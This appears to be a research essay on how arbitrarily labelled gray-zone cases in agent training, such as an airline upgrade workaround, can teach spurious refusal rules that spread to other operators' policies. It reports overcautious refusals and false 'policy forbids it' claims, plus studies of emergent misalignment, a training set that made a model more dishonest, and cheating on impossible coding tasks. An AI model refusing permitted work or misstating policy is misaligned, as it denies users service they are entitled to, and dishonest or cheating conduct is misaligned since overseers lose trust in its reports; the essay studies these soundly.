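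To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Wrongful denials became rarer both when they removed some of the false inventions and when they added true inventions with normal answers. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This is good causal evidence for the first premise, though it comes from question answering rather than customer service. The researchers could write corrective examples because the lightning rod question has a correct answer. Nobody can write them for the upgrade trick until the airline decides how it wants agents to handle it.

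### When the labels contradict each other

Now suppose the labeler entered "refuse" for five of the ten customers and "allow" for the other five. None of the three rules fits any more, and no other rule about upgrades does either, because the ten requests are alike in every relevant way. The agent can fit all ten labels only by using incidental features or memorizing the cases.

Incidental features are easy to find. Each case comes with a membership level, a home city, a number of bags, a payment method and a long conversation. Take a yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with the labels and is present in half of all cases. The chance that it matches ten labels perfectly, in one direction or the other, is

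$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

With about 355 independent features of this kind, there is a 50% chance that at least one matches the labels. An agent could therefore learn that customers with two checked bags are allowed to use the upgrade trick.

Memorization would do less harm, since a rule about one customer's reservation number affects nobody else. But models that generalize well tend not to memorize. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves, for a simplified type of learner, that generalizing well makes reliance on spurious correlations inevitable. Such a learner can avoid this reliance by memorizing its training data, but it then generalizes less well.

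A third possibility is that the model finds no way to tell the ten cases apart and fits only some of the labels. Let $q$ be its probability of refusing and $n$ the number of "refuse" labels. The expected reward over the ten cases is

$$R(q) = nq + (10-n)(1-q).$$

With $n = 5$, this equals 5 whatever the agent does, so on average the reward doesn't push it either way. With $n = 7$, it becomes $3 + 4q$, which is highest when the agent always refuses. Reinforcement learning would push toward refusing all ten customers even though three labels allow the change. Imitation minimizes a different quantity,

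$$L(q) = -n\log q - (10-n)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = n/10$. The imitating agent would refuse 70% of the time. So imitation reproduces a lean in the labels, while reinforcement learning tends to turn it into a firm rule. This matters because a language model that labels gray-zone cases will often lean one way without being consistent. The calculation leaves out the penalty that some developers impose when a model strays far from its starting point, which would soften the effect.

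Research on preference training offers a partial parallel. A developer shows the model two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the model to assign a higher implicit reward to the marked response. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer, the model may learn to favor length.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study a remedy that adds ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature, with the winner picked at random. If $m$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

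$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is smallest at $m = 0$, so training on ties pushes the model toward indifference to the feature. The push is stronger the more the model currently favors one side, and it vanishes if the model is already indifferent. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds the contrasting point that labeling every tie in the same direction injects a bias.

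Uniform labels on gray-zone cases resemble ties that always have the same winner, while contradictory labels resemble ties with random winners. The comparison is imperfect because Moya and colleagues build each tie by altering one response in a known way and balance the two directions, whereas ten airline customers differ in hundreds of ways and each has only one label. Contradictory labels are probably less dangerous than uniform ones, but they could still match one of those differences by chance and teach the agent an unintended rule.

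### Which rule the model prefers

The workaround, silence and basic-economy rules fit the uniform labels equally well, so the labels don't determine which one a model would adopt. That must depend on what the model had already learned and how the training works.

A toy experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* shows this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on different documents between initial training and fine-tuning, a stage known as midtraining. One copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, while the other's explained the same preferences by pro-American values. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same chats, which expressed those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

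The two models learned different values. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the one trained on the pro-America documents gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Models trained on the documents without the cheese chats shifted less, so the chats contributed to the effect. According to Li and colleagues, the general problem is that examples of good behavior underspecify the principle behind it. The chats are like the ten refusals, which an agent could also explain in several ways.

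The cheese result is not very dependable, however. Baines, Bostock and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). For each model and each value, they tested whether the documents and chats together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This is the right test because documents about affordability alone could make a model thriftier without changing what it learns from cheese. Of the twelve comparisons, six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five showed nothing reliable. Of the six models, Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values but none for affordability.

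Baines and colleagues got much stronger results in their own main experiment. In a fictional world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by applying a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that ignores price. They fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches picked the same crew, then tested them on voyages where the two picked different crews. A model that had read about the charter beforehand followed it 90% of the time, while one that had read about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

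Those models learned by imitation. The documents mattered much less when models were trained with reinforcement learning on similar voyages. In one set of models that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points over a control, compared with 34 points under imitation. All the reinforcement-learned models in this set chose the cheapest crew more than half the time. When the models could reason first, the charter-trained one often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. One plausible explanation is that the models already preferred low prices before they read the documents, and that this preference was stronger than anything the documents taught them.

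In the experiment closest to agent training, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used GRPO to train agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for running code. In one version, they added a tag to every factual question that looked like a web-index reference but had no bearing on whether a search was necessary. They then tested the agent on math problems with and without the tag.

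On grade-school math, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. An agent trained without any tags searched in 1.5% of problems with the tag and 0.1% without it. The reward was only for correct answers, not directly for searching in response to the tag, but the tag and useful searches always occurred together in training.

Two further results suggest when such rules form. Placing programming-related tags on the math problems did not clearly increase needless code on factual questions. During training, the agent's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had hardly changed on math, so it may have formed the shortcut only where it was learning. The tag's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put the programming tags on the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. A model that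 already connects a web index with searching learns that shortcut far more readily than one based on an equally predictive tag with an unrelated meaning.

GRPO also favors existing habits because it can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time. Suppose an agent refuses the upgrade trick in two of four attempts and writes both times that basic economy tickets can't be changed. Rewarding the refusals makes that sentence more likely too. Another model might refuse because it distrusts workarounds, and the same label would strengthen that reason instead. The reason may also be unrelated to the disputed question. In Cao's audit, Mistral-Large-3 never mentioned an upgrade in its four attempts at task 45, yet one of them matched the gold refusal.

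The evidence supports the third premise's claim about habits better than its claim about simplicity. The basic-economy rule is the shortest of the three in English, but a model that has read thousands of discussions of loopholes may learn "no workarounds" just as easily. Nobody has a reliable measure of how simple a rule is for a language model, so a developer can't predict which of the three rules an agent would learn.

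### Ten cases against ninety

Ten arbitrarily labeled cases can have a large influence on training even when the other 90 are sound, because GRPO gives the most weight to cases on which the model's attempts split evenly and none to cases it has mastered. In the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the update scales with the variance of the reward within a group of attempts, which is $p(1-p)$ for a model that succeeds with probability $p$.

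Cao's variances allow a rough estimate of how the signal would be divided on the τ²-bench airline tasks. They average 0.110 on the seven gray-zone tasks and 0.068 on the other 43, so the gray-zone share of the total is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.110}{7 \times 0.110 + 43 \times 0.068} = \frac{0.770}{3.694} \approx 21\%.$$

Gray-zone tasks make up 14% of the tasks, but their share of the training signal would be between 20% and 22% in the original version of GRPO, which scales updates by the standard deviation. Cao doesn't report these shares. They are calculated from evaluation runs of three finished models, and indicate how large the signal would have been at the start of training on these tasks rather than what happened in any training run. Some of the variance on the gray-zone tasks also comes from tool errors and other ordinary mistakes.

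The gray-zone cases' share of the variance can grow as training proceeds. In the 100-case example, suppose the agent succeeds 75% of the time on determined cases and 50% of the time on gray-zone ones. The gray-zone cases then account for 13% of the variance. If the agent improves to 98% on determined cases but stays at 50% on gray-zone ones, their share rises to 59%. With ten uniform labels, the agent wouldn't stay at 50% for long. It would soon learn to refuse all ten, and the variance from those cases would fall to zero, but by then it would already have learned the unintended rule.

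Variance measures the strength of the training signal but not its direction. In determined cases, an agent may fail once by miscounting bags and another time by getting a date wrong, and correcting these errors teaches it different things, whereas ten refusals of the same request all shift its behavior in the same direction.

A gray-zone case on which the model always fails teaches it nothing under GRPO. Task 27 of the airline set, where all 12 attempts failed, would have had no effect on any of Cao's three models unless further attempts had succeeded. Imitation works differently. Consider the log-odds of the gold action, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The push on this quantity from a single case is

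$$\text{imitation: } 1-p, \qquad \text{reward: } p(1-p).$$

When the model almost never chooses the gold action, imitation pushes it toward that action with near-maximum strength, even if the label is arbitrary, while the push from the reward is near zero. For imitation, the developer needs a transcript that reaches the gold result, and if the model can't produce one, a stronger model or a person has to.

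A more basic reply to the objection is that the 90 determined cases can't outweigh the ten, because they have no bearing on what to do when the policy is silent. In the crew-assignment experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2%, with voyages on which the charter and profit disagreed and the gold answer was the cheapest crew. The charter-trained model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. With the opposite replacement, the profit-trained model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The other 98% of the examples fit both approaches, so they did not counteract the replacements.

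A contradictory mix, with 10% of the examples favoring the charter and 10% favoring profit, weakened the original preferences of both the charter-trained and the profit-trained model. This is the closest thing to an experiment on contradictory labels, and it suggests that such labels weaken a model's earlier preference even when they don't consistently favor another one.

These results don't prove that ten cases are enough. The 164 replaced examples were a small share of 8,192 but far more than ten, and most conditions had a single training run. The replaced examples also pointed clearly to one of two known motives, whereas ten refusals of the upgrade trick are consistent with at least three rules.

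Some evidence points the other way. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built nine training sets with different artifacts, each in two versions, one with 10% of examples affected and one with 90%. They trained three Llama models on each version, separately using supervised fine-tuning and the preference methods DPO and KTO, for a total of 162 trained models.

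The artifact most like a refusal was in questions about a document, where the preferred response was "no answer" in every affected example. The table shows average accuracy across the three models for this artifact and three others.

| Artifact in the training data | Method | 10% affected | 90% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is always "no answer" | Fine-tuning | 46.5% | 10.8% |
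| The same | KTO | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| The same | DPO | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Correct answers contain a particular word | Fine-tuning | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| Correct answers contain a date | Fine-tuning | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Correct math answers lie between 1 and 5 | Fine-tuning | 53.8% | 64.3% |

Many artifacts did no visible damage, and accuracy sometimes rose. This is partly because an artifact lowers accuracy only when it makes the answer wrong. Saying "no answer" to an answerable question does that, but an answer with a needless date can still be right.

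The 10% column is harder to reconcile with the argument. Fine-tuning with 10% "no answer" examples gave almost the same accuracy as fine-tuning with 10% of the answers containing a particular word. Shuieh and colleagues did not test 0%, so the results could hide a small loss, but they show no sign of a large one. Yet in the crew-assignment experiment, 2% was enough to reverse a model's behavior.

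The difference probably comes from the remaining examples. In the document task, 90% of the examples showed the model answering questions, which is direct evidence against always responding "no answer". In the crew task, the remaining 98% fit both approaches. Whether the other cases contradict the rule seems to matter more than the share of affected cases. In the airline example, 45 approvals are strong evidence against refusing everyone, but no evidence against refusing whenever the policy is silent.

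### What could expose the rule

More training cases from the same source won't expose a spurious rule. Moya and colleagues describe two ways in which DPO can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature. The feature may be more common in the preferred responses, or it may correlate with something that does make a response better. Both are properties of the process that generates the data, so the reliance persists even with unlimited data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the problem to the person who assembles the training set. That person's intent determines both the task and the incidental features of every example, and the model has no way to separate them. If the airline's labeler always refuses the upgrade trick, a thousand more cases from that labeler can teach the model the same wrong rule.

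A test set from the same labeler won't reveal the spurious rule either, because an agent that has learned the rule will match the labels. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same. When the web-index tag made agents search needlessly in 40% of grade-school math problems, their accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the tag, although another cue coincided with a drop of about 12 points. Yang and colleagues removed the needless searches by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a language-model judge considered unnecessary. This worked because a judge can identify a web search as unnecessary for an arithmetic problem. In a gray-zone case, a judge with only the policy to rely on would add another arbitrary label.

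Asking the agent about its rules doesn't reliably show which rules it follows. After the 2% replacement, the charter-trained model mostly chose the cheapest crew, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

A developer can detect some unintended rules by checking the agent's behavior against the policy text. An agent that follows the basic-economy rule will refuse upgrades that the policy expressly allows, so the fourth premise is too strong for spurious rules that break the policy. A developer could catch this rule with a single test customer who wants to upgrade and keep the same flights. The silence rule never contradicts the text, so the developer can't count its refusals as errors without knowing what the operator wants in cases the policy doesn't address.

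## How far a learned rule carries, and whether it reaches unseen policies

The silence rule does little damage if an agent applies it only to airline customers who propose the upgrade trick. It does far more if the same model is deployed by a hotel and refuses a guest's request for a second pillow because the hotel's policy doesn't mention pillows. For a model that serves thousands of operators, how far a rule carries matters about as much as what the rule is. The evidence is easiest to weigh by distance from the training case, starting with a new customer under the same clause, then a different case under the same policy, another operator's policy, and finally conduct unrelated to customer service.

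### New customers under the same policy

PolicyBank helps show how a learned rule carries to similar cases because it stores its lessons as text that people can read. It is a memory system, so the model's weights never change. After each conversation, a second model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, then adds a memory entry, revises one, or changes nothing. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured reservation. It lists when the entry applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do, and includes how the operator's real requirement differs from the written policy. The agent looks up entries as needed in later conversations.

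Choi and colleagues started from seven airline tasks whose gold actions conflict with a literal reading of the policy. Reviewers dispute the label for one of them, task 44, but the task can still test transfer because an agent can apply a wrong lesson to new customers as easily as a right one. For each task they wrote three variants: a simpler version, one that usually had a different customer, and one with complications such as a missing reservation number. The agent was given the variants immediately after the original task. The results below are for Gemini 3 Pro.

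| Feedback after each task | Success rate on new variants | Chance that four attempts at a variant all succeed | Success rate on the original 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no memory) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Clarification written by a person | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Without memory, the agent followed the text and failed almost every variant. When feedback explained the mistake, for example that the agent should have offered compensation, a lesson from one customer usually carried over to the next. Pass-or-fail feedback helped much less and produced erratic results. Choi and colleagues point out that a failing grade doesn't identify which clause the agent misread, so the second model has to guess.

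That is a concern for training, where a reward of 0 or 1 is often the only feedback. The parallel is loose, because reinforcement learning compares many attempts at each case, while the memory system drew its lesson from a single transcript. But the second model also had help that a reward doesn't provide. Its instructions described common kinds of policy gap, including insurance that customers expect to cover more reasons than the policy lists. This is nearly the lesson of task 44, so pass-or-fail feedback might have achieved even less without the hint.

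The size of the effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 30% of the airline variants with no memory and 72% with explanations. Gemini solved 1% with no memory.

### Other cases under the same policy

The agent also applied the lesson from task 44 to a case it didn't fit. At first the agent refused to cancel insured flights for reasons other than health or weather, as the policy directs. The feedback on task 44 marked this as wrong, and the second model broadened the entry. The agent then solved the variants, but on task 47 it applied the broadened entry and let an ineligible customer cancel voluntarily. After that failure, the second model revised the entry again to separate unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

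It is doubtful that the corrected entry converged on the true requirement, although Choi and colleagues describe it that way. In one of their own variants of task 44, the customer cancels because of a "change of plans", and the gold action allows the cancellation. A change of plans sounds voluntary, so the corrected entry would seem to refuse this customer. The human-written clarification accepts any reason the customer gives. The entry fits the cases that came up, and different cases could have produced a different entry.

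The overreach was discovered only because the set included task 47, which had its own gold action. If every insurance case had resembled task 44, the broad rule would have passed every test. The mistake was also easy to fix because the second model could read the entry, compare it with the new failure and rewrite one condition.

A rule in a model's weights has no such entry. Training on task 47 would make that cancellation less likely, but the developer would see only a better score and couldn't tell whether the model had narrowed its rule or learned an exception for one kind of customer. A memory entry also stays with the operator whose feedback produced it. Another airline would start with an empty memory but would get the same weights, including whatever the model had learned from the first airline's labels.

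### Another operator's policy

Much of the research on unseen policies concerns guardrails, models that read a policy and a request and classify the request as allowed or forbidden. Unlike agents, they make one decision and use no tools. But like agents, they have the policy in their prompt, and their developers hope they will follow a new policy when it replaces the old one.

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested this at Bloomberg. They compared five guardrails with general-purpose counterparts from the same model families. One test used a general safety policy of the kind on which developers commonly train guardrails. Another used a policy for financial services, with unfamiliar categories such as partiality in financial advice. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged requests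 that really break the policy) and recall $R$ (the share of violations that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Guardrail | Familiar policy | Financial policy | General-purpose counterpart, familiar policy | Counterpart, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
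| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

In every pair but the smallest of the five, the specialized model did worse on the unseen policy than the model without the specialized training. Llama-Guard-3-8B had a precision of 0.80 on the financial policy, but its recall was 0.55, so it missed 45% of the violations even though their definitions were in its prompt. It apparently relied more on what it had learned to count as a violation under its training policies than on the new policy's text.

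This is evidence that classifiers overfit to their training policies, but a model can overfit in this way even if every label is correct, so the result isn't evidence about gray-zone labels. The errors were also mostly permissive, the opposite of needless refusals.

Liu and colleagues propose varying the policy during training so that a model can't do well by memorizing it. They edit the policy in two ways. In category deletion, they remove one to five risk categories at random, keeping at least one violated category if the request is a violation. In guideline editing, a language model rewrites a definition or adds a category so that a previously allowed request breaks the policy, and the label changes to match. They trained two small models on a mix of original and edited examples, then compared their results on the financial policy with those from ordinary fine-tuning on the original data.

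| F1 on the financial policy | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with edited policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, allowed or forbidden | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, allowed or forbidden | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, which category | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, which category | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

Training with edited policies beat ordinary fine-tuning in every row. For Gemma's allowed-or-forbidden decisions, however, it only restored the performance of the untouched model, which ordinary fine-tuning had reduced. The gains are clearer on the harder task of naming the category, where ordinary fine-tuning had almost destroyed the models' ability to use the new definitions. Repeating the original examples until the dataset was equally large gave Llama an F1 of only 0.67, so the benefit didn't come from extra data.

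Guideline editing alone also scored 0.67, but this time because the model flagged every request (recall 1.00, precision 0.50). All the edits turned allowed requests into forbidden ones, and the model seems to have learned that forbidding is the safe answer. Adding category deletion corrected this and raised the score to 0.83. A set of ten gray-zone cases all labeled "refuse" has a similar imbalance, although the labels on the edited examples were at least meant to follow from the text.

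An agent developer could use the same method with the upgrade trick, writing one version of the airline policy that permits it and another that forbids it. Identical requests would then have opposite gold actions, with the policy clause as the only difference between them. This should help against rules that ignore the policy text, such as refusing whenever anyone mentions basic economy. It wouldn't help against the silence rule, because any request that the edited policy still leaves open would need another arbitrary label.

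### What carries over in an agent's decisions

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this on agents, in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*. They used a Korean model with 27 billion parameters that chooses among seven actions, including answering, calling a tool, asking the user to confirm, handing over to a human and refusing. They trained it further on pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether an action needs the user's confirmation. The pairs covered three boundaries between actions. They trained a control model on the same amount of randomly chosen data from the same field, and trained each version three times. They then tested the models on 300 cases under policies the models had never seen.

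| Boundary | In the added training? | Control | Trained on pairs | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or call a tool | Yes | 64.3% | 81.7% | +17.5 (6.3 to 29.4) |
| Call a tool or ask for confirmation | Yes | 55.2% | 75.2% | +20.0 (5.7 to 34.3) |
| Ask for missing information | Yes | 80.0% | 82.2% | +2.2 (−2.2 to 7.8) |
| Refuse or hand over | No | 66.7% | 71.1% | +4.4 (−3.7 to 12.6) |

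The first two rows matter most for arbitrary labels. A model that learned where to draw the line between two actions applied that skill to new policies. The skill was correct in this case, but there is no obvious reason why a mistaken habit at the same boundary would not transfer too. A developer who labels every workaround "refuse" may therefore also affect how the model treats workarounds at hotels and banks. This is an inference, because Han and colleagues used only determined cases.

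There was no reliable change on the boundary between refusing and handing over, which the training pairs left out. With 45 test cases, the result can't rule out a gain of 10 points, so it is only weak evidence that a habit will carry further across policies than across kinds of decision.

Reasoning may limit how much of the training carries over to unfamiliar policies. When the models had to decide immediately, the one trained on pairs scored 3.1 points higher than the control over the whole test. Both did much better when they could reason first, but the model trained on pairs then scored 1.8 points lower than the control (86.9% versus 88.7%), and the direction of this gap varied between training runs. A model that works through an unfamiliar policy step by step apparently has less need for what it learned from the training pairs.

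This is less reassuring for gray-zone cases, where a model can't reason its way to a single answer from the text and a habit from training could still determine its choice. The crew-assignment models that quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew show that reasoning about a rule doesn't guarantee following it.

### Effects on general conduct

Narrow training can change a model's behavior in conversations unrelated to the training data. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, discovered by Betley and colleagues in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared. In related work on "weird generalization", fine-tuning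 a model on outdated bird names made it act in other ways as though it were in the 19th century.

Insecure code is harmful in itself, so it's a poor stand-in for a refused flight change. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used data that a company might reasonably choose. They wrote right-leaning and left-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. A language-model judge then scored each copy's answers about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a political scale from 0 to 1. One copy scored 0.186 to the right of the original model and the other 0.168 to the left. Fine-tuning on just 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of an HR consultant, moved the model 0.152 to the left.

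These shifts were smaller on Gemma-3, an open model, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. They also shrank when Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one still differed significantly in only two of ten subject areas. An agent's training set also contains many ordinary cases, which could dilute a general effect in the same way.

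People are bad at predicting such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers who read examples identified the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model identified it in 86%. The number of datasets doesn't indicate how common side effects are, because the search was looking for them. But they also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic left that training component out of the next version, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*.

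Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already represents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this by showing that removing a small set of persona-related directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. If this explanation extends to refusals, repeated arbitrary refusals might strengthen a generally strict persona and make the agent stricter everywhere.

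Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment depends on similarity to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. Prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean harmfulness always falls as distance grows. Single answers are somewhat less predictable than this suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts before computing the correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect is uneven across questions and that a model's activity before fine-tuning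 partly predicts where it will appear.

The two accounts could both be partly right, since a persona might be easier to trigger with familiar prompts. For arbitrary labels, the distance result is reassuring about general conduct but worrying about unseen policies. A question about dictators is very unlike an airline conversation, but a hotel conversation is similar to one, with a policy at the top, a list of tools, and a customer who wants something. Similar format alone can matter a great deal, and two operators' agents usually share a format. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, broad misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

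A case from a commercial product shows a rewarded habit crossing from one setting to others. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the reward for it unintentionally favored metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy setting is loosely comparable to an operator's policy, in that it was supposed to affect behavior only when it was on. It accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response elsewhere:

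$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was heavily concentrated where OpenAI had rewarded it, but employees also noticed it in other modes. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning "does not guarantee that learned behaviors stay neatly scoped". Part of the spread came from a feedback loop in later training. A similar loop could form if a developer used one agent's transcripts to train the next. Mentioning goblins is a matter of style, however, and a learned rule for deciding refunds may not spread as easily.

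The main opposing evidence is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this step. All three were then trained to reason, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

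On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. On most tests of ordinary chat, the two copies with extra documents scored about the same. On tests of agents, such as one that checks whether a model cheats when a coding task is impossible, the three copies' average scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In one chat test, the copy that had read about badly behaved systems behaved better, which OpenAI couldn't explain.

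This result is a good reason to doubt that every early influence survives to the final model. The influence lasted longest near the training documents, which fits the pattern of effects fading with distance. But the result is less reassuring about gray-zone labels. The documents came before reasoning training, which had a chance to override them. Gray-zone labels often enter during reinforcement learning, where the reward directly shapes the agent's decisions, and little training may follow. The documents also described what other AI systems did, while rewarding a gold action reinforces the agent's own choice.

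Developers also can't assume that later training will remove the effects of earlier training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviors, and that the link shows up only later, when fine-tuning on one behavior also brings out the other. Training a model on a set of refusals may therefore change other behaviors too, depending on the documents used in earlier training.

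### A direct test with flipped labels

No published experiment appears to change only the labels on gray-zone cases and then measure an agent's decisions under unseen policies. A developer could do this fairly simply by training two copies of one model on the same airline cases, with identical labels on the determined cases. One copy would get "refuse" as the gold action on every gray-zone case, and the other would get "allow". The developer would then test both copies on requests that new policies, such as a hotel's or a bank's, don't address.

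Let $r_R(x)$ be how often the copy trained to refuse turns down request $x$, and $r_A(x)$ how often the copy trained to allow does. Over $N$ test requests, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[r_R(x) - r_A(x)\right].$$

The comparison doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer to any of the test requests, so it could reveal even the silence rule. Apart from chance variation in training, only the flipped labels could make the copies differ.

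The pattern of differences would also help identify which rule the agent learned. The test should include workarounds and requests that the new policies settle, as well as cases they don't address.

| What the refusing copy learned | Workarounds | Other requests the policy doesn't cover | Requests the policy settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about this airline only | No difference | No difference | No difference |
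| Refuse workarounds | More refusals | No difference | No difference |
| Refuse when the policy is silent | More refusals | More refusals | No difference |
| Refuse more often in general | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |

The work of Graham and colleagues is a useful model because they gave the same questions opposite answers. Their balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so a comparison with the original model alone would have been misleading. Two copies therefore aren't quite enough, and a third, trained without the gray-zone cases, would show whether a difference came from the refusing copy, the allowing copy or both. The third copy is especially important with GRPO, because a starting model that already refuses almost every workaround would learn little from the "refuse" labels but could learn a lot from the "allow" labels once it happened to allow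 a few.

Training runs vary, so one run per copy would not be enough. On one measure in the experiment by Han and colleagues, the advantage of the added training was 22.9 points in one pair of runs, 5.9 in another and 0.8 in the third. The number of test requests matters too. With 300 requests, one attempt each and refusal rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on $\Delta$ is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} \approx 0.08,$$

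or 8 percentage points. The calculation treats the two copies' answers as independent, so comparing them request by request could narrow the margin.

Suitable test cases shouldn't be hard to find. Before building their benchmark, Han and colleagues tried to label requests based on real statutes and company policies, using two commercial models as independent judges. The judges agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.47 on one set and 0.40 on another (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers concluded that the boundary they wanted to test "existed in our heads and in our selection criteria" and not in the text, and they abandoned those requests because they needed defensible labels. A set like that would be a good starting point for the flipped-label test, once two careful people had read each policy and confirmed that the disagreement came from the text and not from the models' mistakes.

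The experiment should include agents that reason before acting and agents that don't, since reasoning removed most of the effect of added training in determined cases. It could also include a copy trained on gray-zone cases randomly labeled half "refuse" and half "allow". If that copy behaved like the one trained without gray-zone cases, contradictory labels would be mostly harmless far from the training cases, and developers could concentrate on labels that consistently favor one answer.

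## Why the result is often an overconfident refusal

An agent with a learned habit of refusing may answer the upgrade trick with "Our policy doesn't allow that." This reply can have three faults. The policy may not support the refusal, the agent may be more certain than the text warrants, and the agent tells the customer that the policy forbids something it never mentions. These faults often occur together, but they have different causes, and a developer can fix one without fixing the others.

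Three requests from a basic economy customer show the difference.

| Request | Does the policy support a refusal? | Is certainty justified? | Is "our policy doesn't allow that" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade and keep the same flights (permitted) | No | No | No |
| Fly a day later without upgrading (forbidden) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upgrade, then fly a day later (open) | Yes, but it also supports granting the request | No | No |

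A firm refusal is right for the forbidden request. Yao and colleagues introduce τ-bench with a request of this kind, and their agent refuses the change and proposes cancelling and rebooking instead. For the permitted request, the decision, the certainty and the explanation are all wrong, and a database check would catch the error because the gold action is an upgrade. For the open request, refusing is defensible, and only the certainty and the explanation are wrong. If the labeler entered "refuse" for that request, the reply still earns full reward.

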